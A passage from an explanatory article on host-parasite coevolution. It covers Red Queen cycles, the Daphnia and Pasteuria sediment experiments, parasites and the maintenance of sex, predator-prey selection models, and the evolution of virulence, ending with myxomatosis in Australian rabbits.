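| Generation | Hosts that are type A | Parasites that match A | All hosts infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 94% | 70% |
| 4 | 43% | 98% | 43% |
| 6 | 17% | 95% | 20% |
| 8 | 7% | 28% | 69% |
| 10 | 16% | 0.3% | 84% |
| 12 | 43% | 0.02% | 57% |
| 14 | 75% | 0.02% | 25% |
| 16 | 92% | 0.4% | 8% |

Type A keeps declining after it becomes rare because the parasites take several generations to catch up with the change in the hosts. *Antagonistic Coevolution and Sex* shows the same lag in a computer simulation of eight host types, where each parasite type runs about a quarter of a cycle behind the host it matches.

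By generation 6 only a fifth of the hosts are infected, because most hosts are now B while most parasites still match A. Four generations later, 84% of the hosts are infected, so the low rate in generation 6 did not mean that the population had nearly got rid of its parasites.

Biologists call this pattern negative frequency-dependent selection. Selection favours a type of host while it is rare and works against it once it is common, so no type can take over permanently.

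The model leaves out a good deal. Its swings widen with each cycle, and in a population of ordinary size, a parasite type at 0.02% of the total could easily vanish by chance. Buckingham and Ashby (2022), in *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*, surveyed 219 theoretical papers and found that the outcome depends heavily on such details. For example, cycles tend to be weaker or rarer in models where population sizes change, and random events can either keep a fading cycle going or eliminate a type.

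If real populations cycle, though, they should stay varied, because each type recovers when it becomes rare. *Host-parasite coevolution and its genomic signature* (Ebert and Fields, 2020) reports that studies in many organisms attribute the extraordinary diversity of some regions of the genome to coevolution with parasites. One such region in vertebrates contains the MHC genes, which encode the molecules that display protein fragments to killer T cells. Variety seems to help populations as well as individuals. Paplauskas cites recent evidence that populations with less genetic diversity are more likely to have large epidemics.

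However, the genes responsible are mostly unknown. Ebert (2018) wrote in *Open questions* that biologists still understood the genetic basis of coevolution "only vaguely", and that identifying the genes would let them distinguish between models of it.

### Water fleas from the mud

Exposing hosts to parasites from another time can help distinguish an arms race from a cycle. In an arms race, parasites from the future should infect today's hosts better than today's parasites do, because they have had longer to improve. In a cycle, parasites should do best against hosts of roughly their own time and worse against earlier or later ones.

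Testing this requires hosts and parasites from several years, which is possible with the water flea *Daphnia magna* and *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that lives inside it and stops it reproducing. *Daphnia* eggs and *Pasteuria* spores can both lie dormant for decades in mud, and new mud settles on top of old.

For *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues took two cores from the bottom of a shallow pond in Heverlee, Belgium. They cut the cores into two-centimetre layers, each covering two to four years, with the oldest up to 39 years old. They hatched water fleas from the eggs in each layer and exposed them to *Pasteuria* from the same layer and from the layers just below and above it.

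Parasites from the same layer as the hosts infected 65% of them, on average. Parasites from the layer below, which lived before the hosts, infected 55%, and parasites from the layer above, which lived after them, infected 57%. The parasites had therefore adapted to the hosts of their own time and then lost much of that adaptation within a few years. An arms race can't easily explain why the later parasites infected fewer hosts than those from the same layer.

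The differences in infectivity are modest, and the evidence for them is not overwhelming (P = 0.05). Parasites from the same layer as the hosts were more infectious than past parasites in 10 of 13 layers and more infectious than future ones in 11. The pattern was clear in the first core, where the researchers used three samples of *Pasteuria* per layer, but did not reach significance in the second, where they had only one. Each layer also combines 10 to 20 generations of *Daphnia*, which hides any faster cycling. When Decaestecker and colleagues simulated a matching-alleles model and averaged the results over that many generations, they got a similar peak for contemporary parasites. Without the averaging, parasites from the near future were the most infectious, as expected if parasites lag behind their hosts.

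The parasite's ability to infect contemporary hosts showed no overall trend across the decades, which fits the Red Queen hypothesis. But its virulence, the harm an infection does to its host, rose steadily. *Pasteuria* from later years made more spores and reduced the water fleas' reproduction more. The two traits changed differently, probably because different genes control them.

The pond study is unusual because most of the good evidence for coevolution comes from laboratories. To show directly that two wild species are adapting to each other, researchers have to measure natural selection on both, which Yoder (2025), in *Don’t ask “when is it coevolution?” — ask “how?”*, describes as one of the rarest results in the field. Even in the textbook case of monarch butterflies and the poisonous milkweeds their caterpillars eat, researchers measured selection on the butterfly 16 years after they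 measured it on the plant. The study of *Daphnia* and *Pasteuria* avoids part of this problem, since reviving old populations shows more directly which species adapted to which. But it doesn't show that most wild species coevolve this way, and an earlier study at another site, which compared parasites one year apart, found no sign of it.

Temperature may also disrupt the cycles, which depend on each parasite type having a consistent set of hosts that it can infect. Ramirez and Gibson (2026), in *Temperature Alters Specificity in a Host–Parasite Interaction*, tested this with a worm that attacks peanut roots and *Pasteuria penetrans*, a close relative of the water flea's parasite. They exposed six lines of the worm to parasites from five fields at 25, 30 and 35 °C, and counted spores on 7,620 worms. At two of the three temperatures, whether spores attached depended on the combination of worm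 and parasite, and the combinations in which spores attached best at one temperature were not always the best at another. A rare type of host might therefore have an advantage in a cool month and lose it in a hot one.

It is hard to judge how much this weakens the theory. The experiment measured spore attachment, which is only the first step of infection, and the soil from each field may have contained several types of parasite. Earlier tests with *Daphnia* and its *Pasteuria* found no such effect. Still, nobody has tested many pairs of species this way, so the cycles may be less regular in nature than in models.

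### What sex has to do with it

The Red Queen became a theory of parasites largely because biologists were trying to explain sex. Most animals and plants reproduce sexually, even though sex looks wasteful. Suppose every female has two surviving offspring. A sexual female has on average one daughter and one son, and sons don't bear young. A female that clones herself has two daughters. The ratio of clones to sexual females then doubles every generation, so a clonal lineage that starts as one female in a thousand makes up half of all females after ten generations and 97% after fifteen.

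John Jaenike in 1978 and the British biologist William Hamilton in 1980 proposed that parasites offset the reproductive advantage of cloning. When a successful clone becomes common, all its members share the same defenses. Parasites that can get past those defenses then multiply, and the clone loses its advantage. A sexual female mixes her genes with a male's, so her offspring have new combinations, some of which are rare and therefore safer. Surveys of a freshwater snail in which sexual and cloned individuals live side by side fit the theory, because sexual snails are more common where there are more parasites.

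*Running with the Red Queen* (Morran, Schmidt and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea on *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. Most of these worms are hermaphrodites, which can either fertilise themselves or mate with a male. Over time, self-fertilisation has a similar effect to cloning, because it brings in no genes from other worms. The researchers used three kinds of population: worms with a mutation that left them able only to self-fertilise, worms that could reproduce only by mating (outcrossing), and ordinary worms that could do either. They treated all three with a chemical that causes mutations, to give natural selection some variety to work on.

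The parasite was *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium that can kill a worm within a day of the worm eating it. Some populations were never exposed to live *Serratia*, and others were exposed to the same original strain every generation, with no chance for it to evolve. A third set faced bacteria that could evolve, because the researchers took each new batch from the bodies of worms that the previous batch had killed within 24 hours. The experiment ran for 30 worm generations, with five populations of each kind under each condition.

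All five self-fertilising worm populations that faced evolving bacteria died out within 20 generations, and none of the other populations did. In the self-fertilising worms that lasted longest, the death rate more than tripled in ten generations as the bacteria improved and the worms apparently did not adapt. The outcrossing worms did adapt, and by the end the bacteria that had evolved alongside them killed fewer of them than the original bacteria had at the start.

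The ordinary worms, which could use either method, are perhaps the most informative. At first about 20% of them outcrossed. Within eight generations of exposure to *Serratia*, more than 70% did, whether or not the bacteria were evolving. The rate then gradually fell against the unchanging strain but stayed high against the evolving one. So outcrossing helps a population adapt to a new enemy, but once the population has adapted, the burden of producing males outweighs that benefit unless the enemy keeps changing.

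Penley, Ha and Morran (2017), in *Evolution of Caenorhabditis elegans host defense under selection by the bacterial parasite*, measured how much outcrossing helps worms adapt to a parasite. After 30 generations with an unchanging strain of the parasite, fitness had risen by 131% in worms that always outcrossed and by 24% in worms that could either outcross or self-fertilize. Part of this gap arose because the outcrossing worms started with lower fitness.

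Other experiments with the same worm had the opposite result. In *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing*, Masri, Schulte and colleagues (2013) reported two coevolution experiments with a different bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*. Males became less common in both because they were more vulnerable to infection, so the parasite removed the worms on which outcrossing depends. Theory also suggests that only very harmful parasites can offset the disadvantages of sex. Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing* that this may limit how widely the Red Queen applies. *Serratia* is among the most harmful parasites, but many others are much milder and may not be enough to explain why so many species have sex.

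Evidence from other animals supports the more modest claim that mixing genes helps a host keep up with its parasites. *Antagonistic experimental coevolution with a parasite increases host recombination frequency* reports that flour beetles evolving alongside a parasite came to shuffle their chromosomes more and kept more genetic diversity than beetles without the parasite.

### Adapting to an enemy that adapts

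The worms show what an evolving parasite does to its host. Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues (2010), in *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution*, studied how an evolving host affects its parasite. They used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and the phage phi-2, whose coevolution escalates in broth and cycles in soil.

In one set of flasks, the bacteria and the phage could both evolve. Every 48 hours the researchers moved 1% of the whole culture to a fresh flask. In the other set, only the phage could evolve. At each transfer the researchers separated out the phage and gave it new bacteria from a frozen stock of the original strain.

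The phage's genes changed far faster where the bacteria could evolve too. Separate populations of the phage also diverged more from one another, which suggests they had evolved differently in response to different changes in their hosts. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* mentions a similar result for another phage and the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

Once a parasite is well suited to a host that is not evolving, most further changes make it worse. If the host keeps evolving new defences, some new changes in the parasite remain useful, so the host's evolution speeds up the parasite's. The experiment measured this in a flask with a single host and a single virus, and the effect may be weaker where either has other enemies.

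### The mark on mammals

Viruses have left a measurable mark on mammalian genes. In *Viruses are a dominant driver of protein adaptation in mammals*, Enard, Cai and colleagues (2016) began with 9,861 proteins shared by 24 mammal species. They used published laboratory studies to identify 1,256 that physically interact with a virus. Only about a fifth of those have a known role in immunity. Most do ordinary work in the cell, such as switching genes on or carrying molecules.

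To find out how much of the change in these proteins was adaptive, they compared two kinds of mutation. Some mutations alter a protein and others are silent, leaving it the same. Let P be the ratio of altering to silent differences among living humans, and D the same ratio for the differences between humans and chimpanzees. If none of the altering changes had been useful, P and D should be about equal. Useful changes spread quickly through a species, so they add to D while adding very little to P. The share of the altering changes that were adaptive is then

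α = 1 − P/D

With P at 0.4 and D at 0.5, for example, α would be 0.2, or one change in five.

α was 0.19 for the proteins that interact with viruses and −0.02 for the rest. The negative value means that the test detected no adaptation in those other proteins, though it tends to underestimate adaptation. The gap remained when Enard and colleagues compared proteins with similar functions and levels of activity. They estimate that viruses have driven close to 30% of all adaptive changes in the human proteins that other mammals share, although only about 13% of those proteins are known to interact with viruses.

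These proteins evolve more slowly than others overall, because most changes to them do damage. Viruses tend to use the proteins that are most harmful for a cell to change, much as K3L exploits the site on PKR that has to fit eIF2α. Mammals have still kept adapting to viruses in small steps, wherever a protein could change without losing its function. The data cover only changes in the host, so they can't show how often a virus evolved a way around each one.

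### Getting free of one parasite

Hosts sometimes escape a particular parasite for good. In early laboratory studies of phages, mostly with *E. coli*, the bacteria would evolve resistance, the phage would sometimes evolve a way past it, and then the bacteria would evolve a resistance that the phage never overcame. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reports that these contests typically lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles. The bacteria usually won by altering the surface molecule that the phage attached to. Many different mutations can do that, and the phage may have no mutation that lets it attach to the altered molecule. Which side has more ways to adapt varies between pairs of species, and it strongly influences which side gains the lead.

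A bacterium that has shut out one phage can still be infected by others that use different molecules. A host also can't build up defences against everything, because defences use resources that could have gone into offspring. Paplauskas lists 13 studies of how hosts evolved in response to epidemics. Resistance rose in seven, fell in three, and varied between populations in the other three, rising in some and falling in others. One likely reason for the mixed results is that resistance can reduce reproduction. When infection is rare or that reduction is large, a less resistant host can leave more descendants.

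New parasites also keep arriving from other species. Brockhurst and colleagues argue that any one parasite will probably lose any one host eventually, so the lineages that last are those that can move to new hosts. A new host's defences did not evolve against the parasite, and natural selection on the host can be very strong. Brockhurst and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis, which emerged in humans after people began to live in cities. Granulysin, a gene associated with resistance to the disease, shows one of the strongest signs of natural selection in the human lineage.

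## What decides which side is ahead?

Parasites have larger populations and shorter generations than their hosts, so they should get past defences faster than hosts can evolve new ones. A trypanosome, for example, can go through more than 30,000 generations in one human generation. Yet hosts survive and often thrive, which the American research institute NIMBioS called a paradox in *Escaping Parasites and Pathogens* (2012).

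Biologists can check which side is ahead by testing parasites on hosts from their own area and on hosts from elsewhere. If a parasite infects the local hosts better, it has presumably kept up with their defences. According to *Reciprocal cross infection of sticklebacks with the diphyllobothriidean cestode Schistocephalus solidus*, a study of a tapeworm in fish, parasites are usually expected to do better on local hosts because of their short generations and large numbers. Several studies have found this, but others have found that the hosts were better adapted, and some have found no difference. *Local adaptation of both plant and pathogen*, a study of switchgrass and a rust fungus that infects it, reports adaptation on both sides.

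Which side is ahead seems to depend a good deal on how much each side moves around. *A synthesis of experimental work on parasite local adaptation* (Greischar and Koskella, 2007) combined 54 studies of 57 host-parasite pairs. Parasites that migrated more than their hosts were adapted to the local hosts significantly more often than parasites that migrated less. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Local Adaptation between Interacting Species* (Hoeksema and Forde, 2008) also found that the best predictor was relative gene flow, which is how much one species' genes move between populations compared with the other's. But this held only among experiments with a reciprocal design, in which researchers test parasites and hosts from each place against those from the other. When the remaining experiments were included, no trait of the species explained the results.

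Migration can help a population that has run out of useful variants by bringing in new ones from elsewhere. *Differential impact of simultaneous migration on coevolving hosts and parasites* adds that too much migration can have the opposite effect, by making all the populations alike.

All of these tests are snapshots, so if hosts and parasites go through cycles, which side seems ahead may depend on when researchers look. Still, if short generations were enough to put parasites ahead, the results would be much less mixed.

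### Power that a weak party can hold

A parasite that evolves faster than its host may still lose most of their encounters, because evolving faster doesn't necessarily give it more power in a single contest. Queller and Strassmann list ten kinds of power: proximity or distance, timing, size and strength, weapons, barriers, information, flexibility, complexity, numbers and choice of partner. Large animals generally have the advantage in size and complexity, but small organisms can have several of the other kinds of power.

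Timing can decide a contest between very unequal opponents. In some stingless bees, a worker sometimes lays an egg in the same cell as one of the queen's. The worker's egg hatches first, and the larva kills the queen's offspring. In other cases it is better to act last. A queen ant sets the initial ratio of males to females among her young, but the workers then control how much food and care each sex gets.

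Proximity matters because a parasite can't affect a host it can't reach. At the molecular level, contact means binding. The poison of some newts binds to channels in the nerves and muscles of the snakes that eat them, and some snakes resist it because they have evolved channels of a slightly different shape. Once inside, a small organism can also use its host as a barrier, as HIV does in a resting cell and some wasp larvae do inside the galls (swellings) they cause on plants.

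The side with better information can often get ahead with less effort than force would take. Ants learn the chemical signature of their colony when they become adults. Slave-making ants exploit this by taking the young of other species, which grow up in the foreign nest and work for it as if it were their own. The raiders don't need to overpower the workers every day, because the workers can't tell that they are in the wrong colony.

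Numbers can make up for individual weakness, and bacteria typically have to exceed some threshold number to infect a host. But a small exploiter can also be outnumbered. Normally, each of an animal's two copies of a gene has an even chance of getting into any given egg or sperm. Some genes improve their odds, for instance by killing the sperm that carry the other copy. Such a gene is a parasite on the rest of the genome, and the genome usually suppresses it. Queller and Strassmann suggest two possible reasons. The parasitic gene harms thousands of other genes, and a mutation in any of them might stop it. Those genes can also work together to build complicated machinery, which a short stretch of DNA cannot do.

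Besides speed of reproduction, evolvability depends on a gene's other effects and on a lineage's past experience with its opponent. When food runs out, the cells of a social amoeba form a stalk, which dies, and spores, which survive. One mutant ignores the signal to become stalk, which should be a great advantage, but the same mutation keeps it out of the spores. When the brown tree snake reached Guam, it devastated the island's birds, which had no recent history with snakes and had apparently lost their defences against such predators. With cancer, the attacker is usually the one that lacks experience, because each cancer has to evolve from scratch in a body whose ancestors have been evolving defences against cancer for a very long time.

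The other large factor is how strongly natural selection acts on each side, which depends on how much each has to lose and how often they meet.

### Life, dinner and rare enemies

When a fox chases a rabbit, the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. Dawkins and Krebs (1979) called this the life-dinner principle in *Arms races between and within species*. A rabbit that loses one race leaves no more offspring, while a fox can lose many races and still breed. Selection for speed should therefore be stronger on rabbits, and rabbits should end up ahead.

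Dawkins also proposed the rare-enemy effect, which often favors the other side. If foxes are scarce, most rabbits never meet one, and a slow rabbit does about as well as a fast one, but foxes chase rabbits all the time. An animal is under weak selection to beat an opponent it seldom meets, even when meeting it is usually fatal.

Queller and Strassmann thought the rare-enemy effect was probably the sounder of the two, since a fox that loses every race also dies. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put both ideas into one model to find out when each prevails. It uses these quantities:

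- Nx and Ny are the numbers of prey and predators.
- a is the number of attacks each predator makes per unit of time, and p is the share of attacks that succeed, so ap is the number of kills per predator.
- μx and μy are the rates at which prey and predators die from everything else, such as disease.
- b is the predators' sensitivity to hunger. Hunger kills them at a rate of b/(ap), so the danger rises steeply as kills become scarce.

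A prey animal faces aNy/Nx attacks per unit of time, of which a share p are fatal. The two death rates are therefore

prey: μx + ap × (Ny/Nx)

predators: μy + b/(ap)

Average lifespan is one divided by the death rate, and the model assumes that animals leave offspring in proportion to how long they live. The strength of selection is then the proportional gain in lifespan from a small change in p, downwards for prey and upwards for predators. Comparing the two gives the condition for selection to be stronger on the prey:

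b < (ap)² × (Ny/Nx) × (μy/μx)

So the life-dinner principle holds if predators tolerate hunger well enough, but the tolerance they need depends on all the other quantities. Suppose each predator makes one kill every two units of time, so that ap = 0.5, and that μx and μy are both 1.

| Prey per predator | Selection is stronger on prey if b is below | Share of prey deaths due to the predator |
|---|---|---|
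| 1 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.5% |

As the last column suggests, the inequality simplifies to a comparison of causes of death. Selection is stronger on whichever species owes a larger share of its deaths to the contest, through capture for the prey and hunger for the predator. With 100 prey per predator, the predator causes only about one in 200 prey deaths. Selection is then stronger on the prey only if hunger causes an even smaller share of predator deaths, which seems unlikely for most animals that hunt.

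It also explains the odd result that selection would be equally strong on both species if the contest caused every death on both sides (μx and μy both zero), however well or badly the predators coped with hunger.

Prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot, so the rare-enemy effect should often prevail. McLean and colleagues cite studies of food webs in which animals' traits for catching food typically evolved much faster than their traits for avoiding being eaten. This is the opposite of what the life-dinner principle predicts.

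The species under stronger selection isn't necessarily ahead, so a second model lets both species evolve a running speed. Speeds within each species vary around an average with a standard deviation of 1, and the faster animal wins each chase. When the two averages are equal, half of all attacks succeed, and a small gain in speed by either species changes the outcome of many chases. When the averages are four units apart, the same gain has only about 2% of that effect. This weakens selection on the faster species, as expected, but it weakens selection on the slower one just as much. A rabbit slightly faster than other rabbits gains almost nothing if every fox can still catch it.

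For this reason, races in the model often settle into a steady gap, with both species getting faster at the same rate. Predators are ahead when there are many prey per predator, and prey are ahead when there are few. Predators can come close to winning every chase, because prey that always lose may be under very little pressure to improve if they are seldom attacked. Prey never come close to escaping every time, because a predator that almost always fails is under intense pressure to improve.

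The model also partly answers the puzzle about generation times, because the species with the shorter generation was not always ahead. Evolving faster is still an advantage in a conflict, but other differences can outweigh it. The model leaves out factors that could matter in nature, including the drawbacks of being fast, changes in population size, and predators that pick out the weak.

### When the exploiter is the more numerous side

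Parasites often outnumber their hosts, which seems to reverse the result. With 100 parasites per host and the other values unchanged, the threshold for b rises to 25, which is 10,000 times the threshold with 100 prey per predator. Selection would then almost certainly be stronger on the host.

McLean and colleagues suggest that relative numbers should matter for parasites too, but this inequality doesn't directly apply to them. It describes an animal that hunts repeatedly and gradually starves if it fails, whereas a virus particle infects at most one cell. Counting individual parasites is also misleading, because ten billion virus particles in one person are only one infection in the human population. Selection on the host depends on how many hosts become infected and how much harm the infection does.

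Suppose infection halves the number of offspring a host leaves. If the parasite infects 80% of hosts, a fully resistant host leaves 67% more offspring than the average susceptible one. If it infects one host in a thousand, the advantage is 0.05%, and selection will remove resistance that reduces reproduction by more than that. But the parasite has to get past a host's defences in every generation or leave no descendants. A parasite that infects few hosts is therefore a rare enemy, even if each of those hosts contains billions of copies of it.

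The life-dinner principle can also favor the parasite. Many infections are mild, so the host may lose only a dinner, while the parasite may lose its life if it fails to infect. *Trematode parasites infect or die in snail hosts* (2011) tested whether failure is fatal, using a parasitic flatworm and freshwater snails. Snails from the parasite's own area were mostly susceptible, and snails from elsewhere were mostly resistant. The snails killed the parasites that failed to infect them, so those parasites could not pass through the gut unharmed and try another snail. Selection against parasites that don't match the local snails should therefore be strong.

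*Pasteuria ramosa*, the bacterium from the pond mud, can survive a failed infection and infect another host later. In *The bacterial parasite Pasteuria ramosa is not killed if it fails*, King, Auld and colleagues (2012) fed its spores to water fleas and found that the spores could generally still infect after passing through the gut of either a resistant or a susceptible animal. Some remained infectious even after several weeks in a freezer. Meeting a resistant host may therefore do little more than delay *Pasteuria*, which should weaken selection on it to match the water fleas. Some selection evidently remains, because the pond's bacteria did track the water fleas of their own time.

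### Does complexity protect the host?

The host's most obvious advantage, which the discussion so far leaves out, is that it can have many defences. Gilman, Nuismer and Jhwueng (2012) argue in *Coevolution in multidimensional trait space favours escape from parasites and pathogens* that this could be why parasites don't dominate.

Models of coevolution have mostly given each species one trait, such as the thickness of the camellia's fruit wall and the length of the weevil's snout. In nature several traits are usually involved. Wild parsnip resists the parsnip webworm, an insect, partly through its flowering time and partly through natural insecticides. Fish such as tuna and halibut have a layer of mucus and also secrete substances that kill parasites. A predator has to find, catch and subdue its prey, and the prey can have a defence at each stage.

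Gilman and colleagues modelled hosts and parasites with several traits each and found that hosts became more likely to escape as the number of traits increased. *Multidimensional coevolution, no oscillation overthruster required* (2012), a blog post about the paper, explains that the host has to get away from the parasite in only one trait, while the parasite has to keep up in all of them. If the parasite evolves quickly in one trait and slowly in another, the host can escape in the slower one.

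They also ran simulations that followed individual organisms. In these, selection tended to produce hosts that were strong in one defence and weak in another. Such a population has more difficulty improving all its defences together, which slows the host's escape. The problem shrank as the number of traits grew, so it limits hosts with two defences more than hosts with eight.

This result comes from models, and it shows what can happen rather than how often it does. It also assumes that a parasite that fails against one defence fails altogether, which isn't always true.

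### Barriers and openings

Two simple sums show how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a host has five barriers, a parasite gets through each of them half the time, and success at one makes no difference to the next. The chance of getting through them all is

0.5⁵ = 0.03

or about 3%. Now suppose instead that a host has 200 parts, that each has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and that a parasite needs only one flaw. The chance that there is at least one is

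1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

or 87%. Both hosts are complex. But adding a barrier to the first makes it safer, whereas adding a part to the second makes it more vulnerable.

Infection often works like the first sum because it happens in steps. *Resolving the infection process reveals striking differences in the contribution of environment* separates several of them. The host has to come across the parasite, which some hosts avoid through their behaviour. A dormant parasite has to become active. It then has to enter the host's tissues, often by attaching to them first. Once inside, it faces further defences. *An alternative route of bacterial infection associated with a novel resistance locus*, also about water fleas and *Pasteuria*, points out that blocking a single step can make a host totally resistant. As its title indicates, though, the bacterium has more than one way in, and a barrier on one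 route doesn't block another.

Whether repeated attempts improve on the 3% depends on why the parasite gets through each barrier half the time. If the reason is luck, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 96%. If the reason is fit, so that half of all types of parasite can pass a given barrier and the other half never can, a million copies of the wrong type will all fail. Only a new variant can then succeed, and it has to fit every barrier that the old one didn't.

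Several barriers protect a host much better when a parasite has to pass them all at once, as HIV shows. A mutation that gets past one defence can arise 1,000 times a day, or about once in every 100,000 newly infected cells. If killer T cells recognised three fragments of the virus, and the virus needed one particular mutation in each to survive, all three would arise together in about one cell in 10¹⁵, or roughly once in 27,000 years. The virus could acquire them far sooner if each mutation helped a little without the others, or if it met the three kinds of T cell one after another.

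Evolution doesn't necessarily maintain every barrier, either. A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest and leaves the owners to raise the chick. Dawkins and Krebs were puzzled that hosts so good at detecting cuckoo eggs are so bad at detecting cuckoo chicks, which often look nothing like their own. Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, explains this with an extension of the rare-enemy effect. Birds that throw out cuckoo eggs hardly ever see a cuckoo chick, so selection to recognise chicks is weak. The better the first defence works, the weaker the selection for a second one, so a cuckoo whose egg does get through may meet no further resistance.

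If this is right, defences against chicks should evolve mainly in birds that fail to stop the eggs. Gerygones, a group of small Australian warblers, fit the prediction. They accept the eggs of the little bronze-cuckoo, perhaps because the eggs are dark and hard to see in a roofed nest, but footage shows them picking up live cuckoo chicks and dropping them out of the nest. The studies were small, and Grim notes that few researchers had looked for such behaviour in other species, so it may be more common than it seems.

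Some features of hosts look more like the second sum. *Ancient RNA virus epidemics through the lens of recent adaptation* lists about 4,500 human proteins that are known to interact physically with viruses, close to a quarter of the proteins that human genes encode. Defences can also be openings. HIV lives in CD4 T cells, which are immune cells, and an animal without them could not catch it. In Avida, a computer system in which programs parasitise one another, a parasite can infect any host that shares at least one of its functions.

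But a single protein that a virus interacts with is not usually enough to make the host vulnerable. Fourteen of the viruses in the list interact with more than 100 human proteins each, and many of these interactions help the virus to multiply. If a virus needs several of these proteins, a change in any one of them might stop it. Other interactions hinder the virus, because some of the proteins are defences.

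The first sum therefore tends to describe a host facing one kind of parasite, and the second a host facing all the kinds it might meet. A host with ten barriers, each stopping half the kinds that reach it, would let in one kind in 1,024. If it met 10,000 kinds, about ten would still get in.

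## Do parasites ever destroy or replace their hosts?

A parasite turns some of its host's food, cells or energy into copies of itself, and if it takes too much, the host dies. For most of the twentieth century, biologists expected parasites to become harmless in the long run for this reason. Theobald Smith, the American pathologist usually credited with the idea, reasoned that a parasite gains nothing by harming its host and loses its home if the host dies. Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023), in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, explain why the idea lost support.

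### The cost of killing too fast

The theory that replaced it starts from the basic reproductive number, R₀, which is the average number of hosts that one infected host goes on to infect when no others have the infection yet. *Beyond Mortality* gives the textbook formula:

R₀ = β / (μ + α + γ)

Here β is the rate at which an infected host infects others. The denominator is the sum of the rates at which infections end through death from unrelated causes (μ), death from the infection (α), and recovery (γ). Dividing 1 by this sum gives the average length of an infection, so R₀ is the number of new infections per day times the number of days.

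If a parasite could change α without affecting anything else, the best value of α would be zero, as Smith thought. The epidemiologist Roy Anderson and the ecologist Robert May objected that a parasite can't multiply without doing some damage, and that parasites that multiply more usually spread more. In that case β rises with α, and the best value of α depends on the shape of that curve.

Suppose that recovery and unrelated deaths together end infections at a rate of 0.1 per day, and that

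β = α / (0.1 + α)

so that β climbs quickly at first and then levels off towards one new infection a day.

| Death rate from infection (α, per day) | Share of infected hosts killed | New infections per day (β) | Length of infection (days) | R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 0.09 | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 33% | 0.33 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.50 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 67% | 0.67 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
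| 1 | 91% | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The gentlest and the deadliest strains both have an R₀ below 1, so they die out. The most successful strain is in between, but it still kills half the hosts it infects. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* points out that if β rose in proportion to α instead of levelling off, R₀ would keep rising and selection would favour the deadliest strain possible.

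Selection favours whichever strain infects the most hosts, even if the host population collapses as a result. The host species usually survives because the parasite runs short of hosts. If contacts fall in proportion to the population, then once the population has shrunk to a fraction s of its original size, each infected host infects only s × R₀ others. With R₀ at 2.5, this falls below 1 when fewer than 40% of the hosts are left, and the infection then declines.

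Kun and colleagues describe many parasites that violate the theory's assumptions. Ebola can spread from corpses, so the host's death doesn't end transmission, and the baculovirus that makes caterpillars climb needs them to die in order to spread. Harm that comes after the infectious period doesn't hurt the parasite. When two strains share a host, the one that uses it up faster may leave more descendants than the other, even though both lose the host sooner. A parasite that lives in several species can destroy one of them and survive in the others.

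Medicine can also help deadlier parasites spread by keeping their hosts alive. Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, was once rarely fatal. The vaccine keeps birds from falling ill but doesn't stop them from catching and passing on the virus, so strains that kill unvaccinated birds too quickly to spread widely among them can now spread among vaccinated birds.

The trade-off is also less well supported than its prominence suggests. Kun and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of only nine studies that found roughly the expected relationship between virulence and transmission, but the result was not statistically significant. *Growth rate, transmission mode and virulence in human pathogens* compared different diseases and found that faster-growing pathogens tended to kill a smaller share of patients, the reverse of the usual assumption, though other differences between the diseases could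 hide a trade-off within each one. HIV has become more virulent in Italy, the Netherlands and the United States, and less so in Uganda. The theory is good at explaining why parasites needn't evolve towards either harmlessness or always killing their hosts, but much less good at predicting what a particular parasite will do.

### Rabbits in Australia

According to *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, Anderson and May developed their theory partly to explain what happened to Australia's rabbits. European settlers had introduced the rabbits, which became a serious pest, and in 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus to control them. In its natural host, a South American forest rabbit called the tapeti, the virus causes a harmless lump in the skin. In European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, and the released strain killed 99.8% of the animals it infected. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of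 Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the virus killed tens if not hundreds of millions of rabbits within a few months.

Mosquitoes carry the myxoma virus on their mouthparts after probing the infected skin of a living rabbit. The original strain killed rabbits in 10 to 12 days, which left mosquitoes little time to pick it up. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that slightly milder strains became dominant within two years, even though people kept releasing the original. These milder strains still killed at least 90% of infected rabbits. Between 1951 and 1980, most samples from the field killed between 60% and 95%, after an average of 17 to 28 days. The mildest strains also did badly because the rabbits' immune systems could control them, which is how *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains the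 success of moderate strains. Much the same thing happened in Europe after a landowner in France released a different strain in 1952.

The rabbits were evolving too. In *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (2023), Cooke, Taggart and Patel put the results of 45 years of infection trials on a single scale. Resistance rose by 2.37 standard deviations in the first ten years, about ten rabbit generations. By 1961 the original strain killed only 71% of the rabbits from one part of Victoria, and by the 1990s most wild rabbits recovered from it easily. According to *COVID‐19, varying genetic resistance to viral disease and immune tolerance checkpoints*, resistance could rise without new mutations because selection worked on variants of immune genes, including MHC genes, that some rabbits already had.

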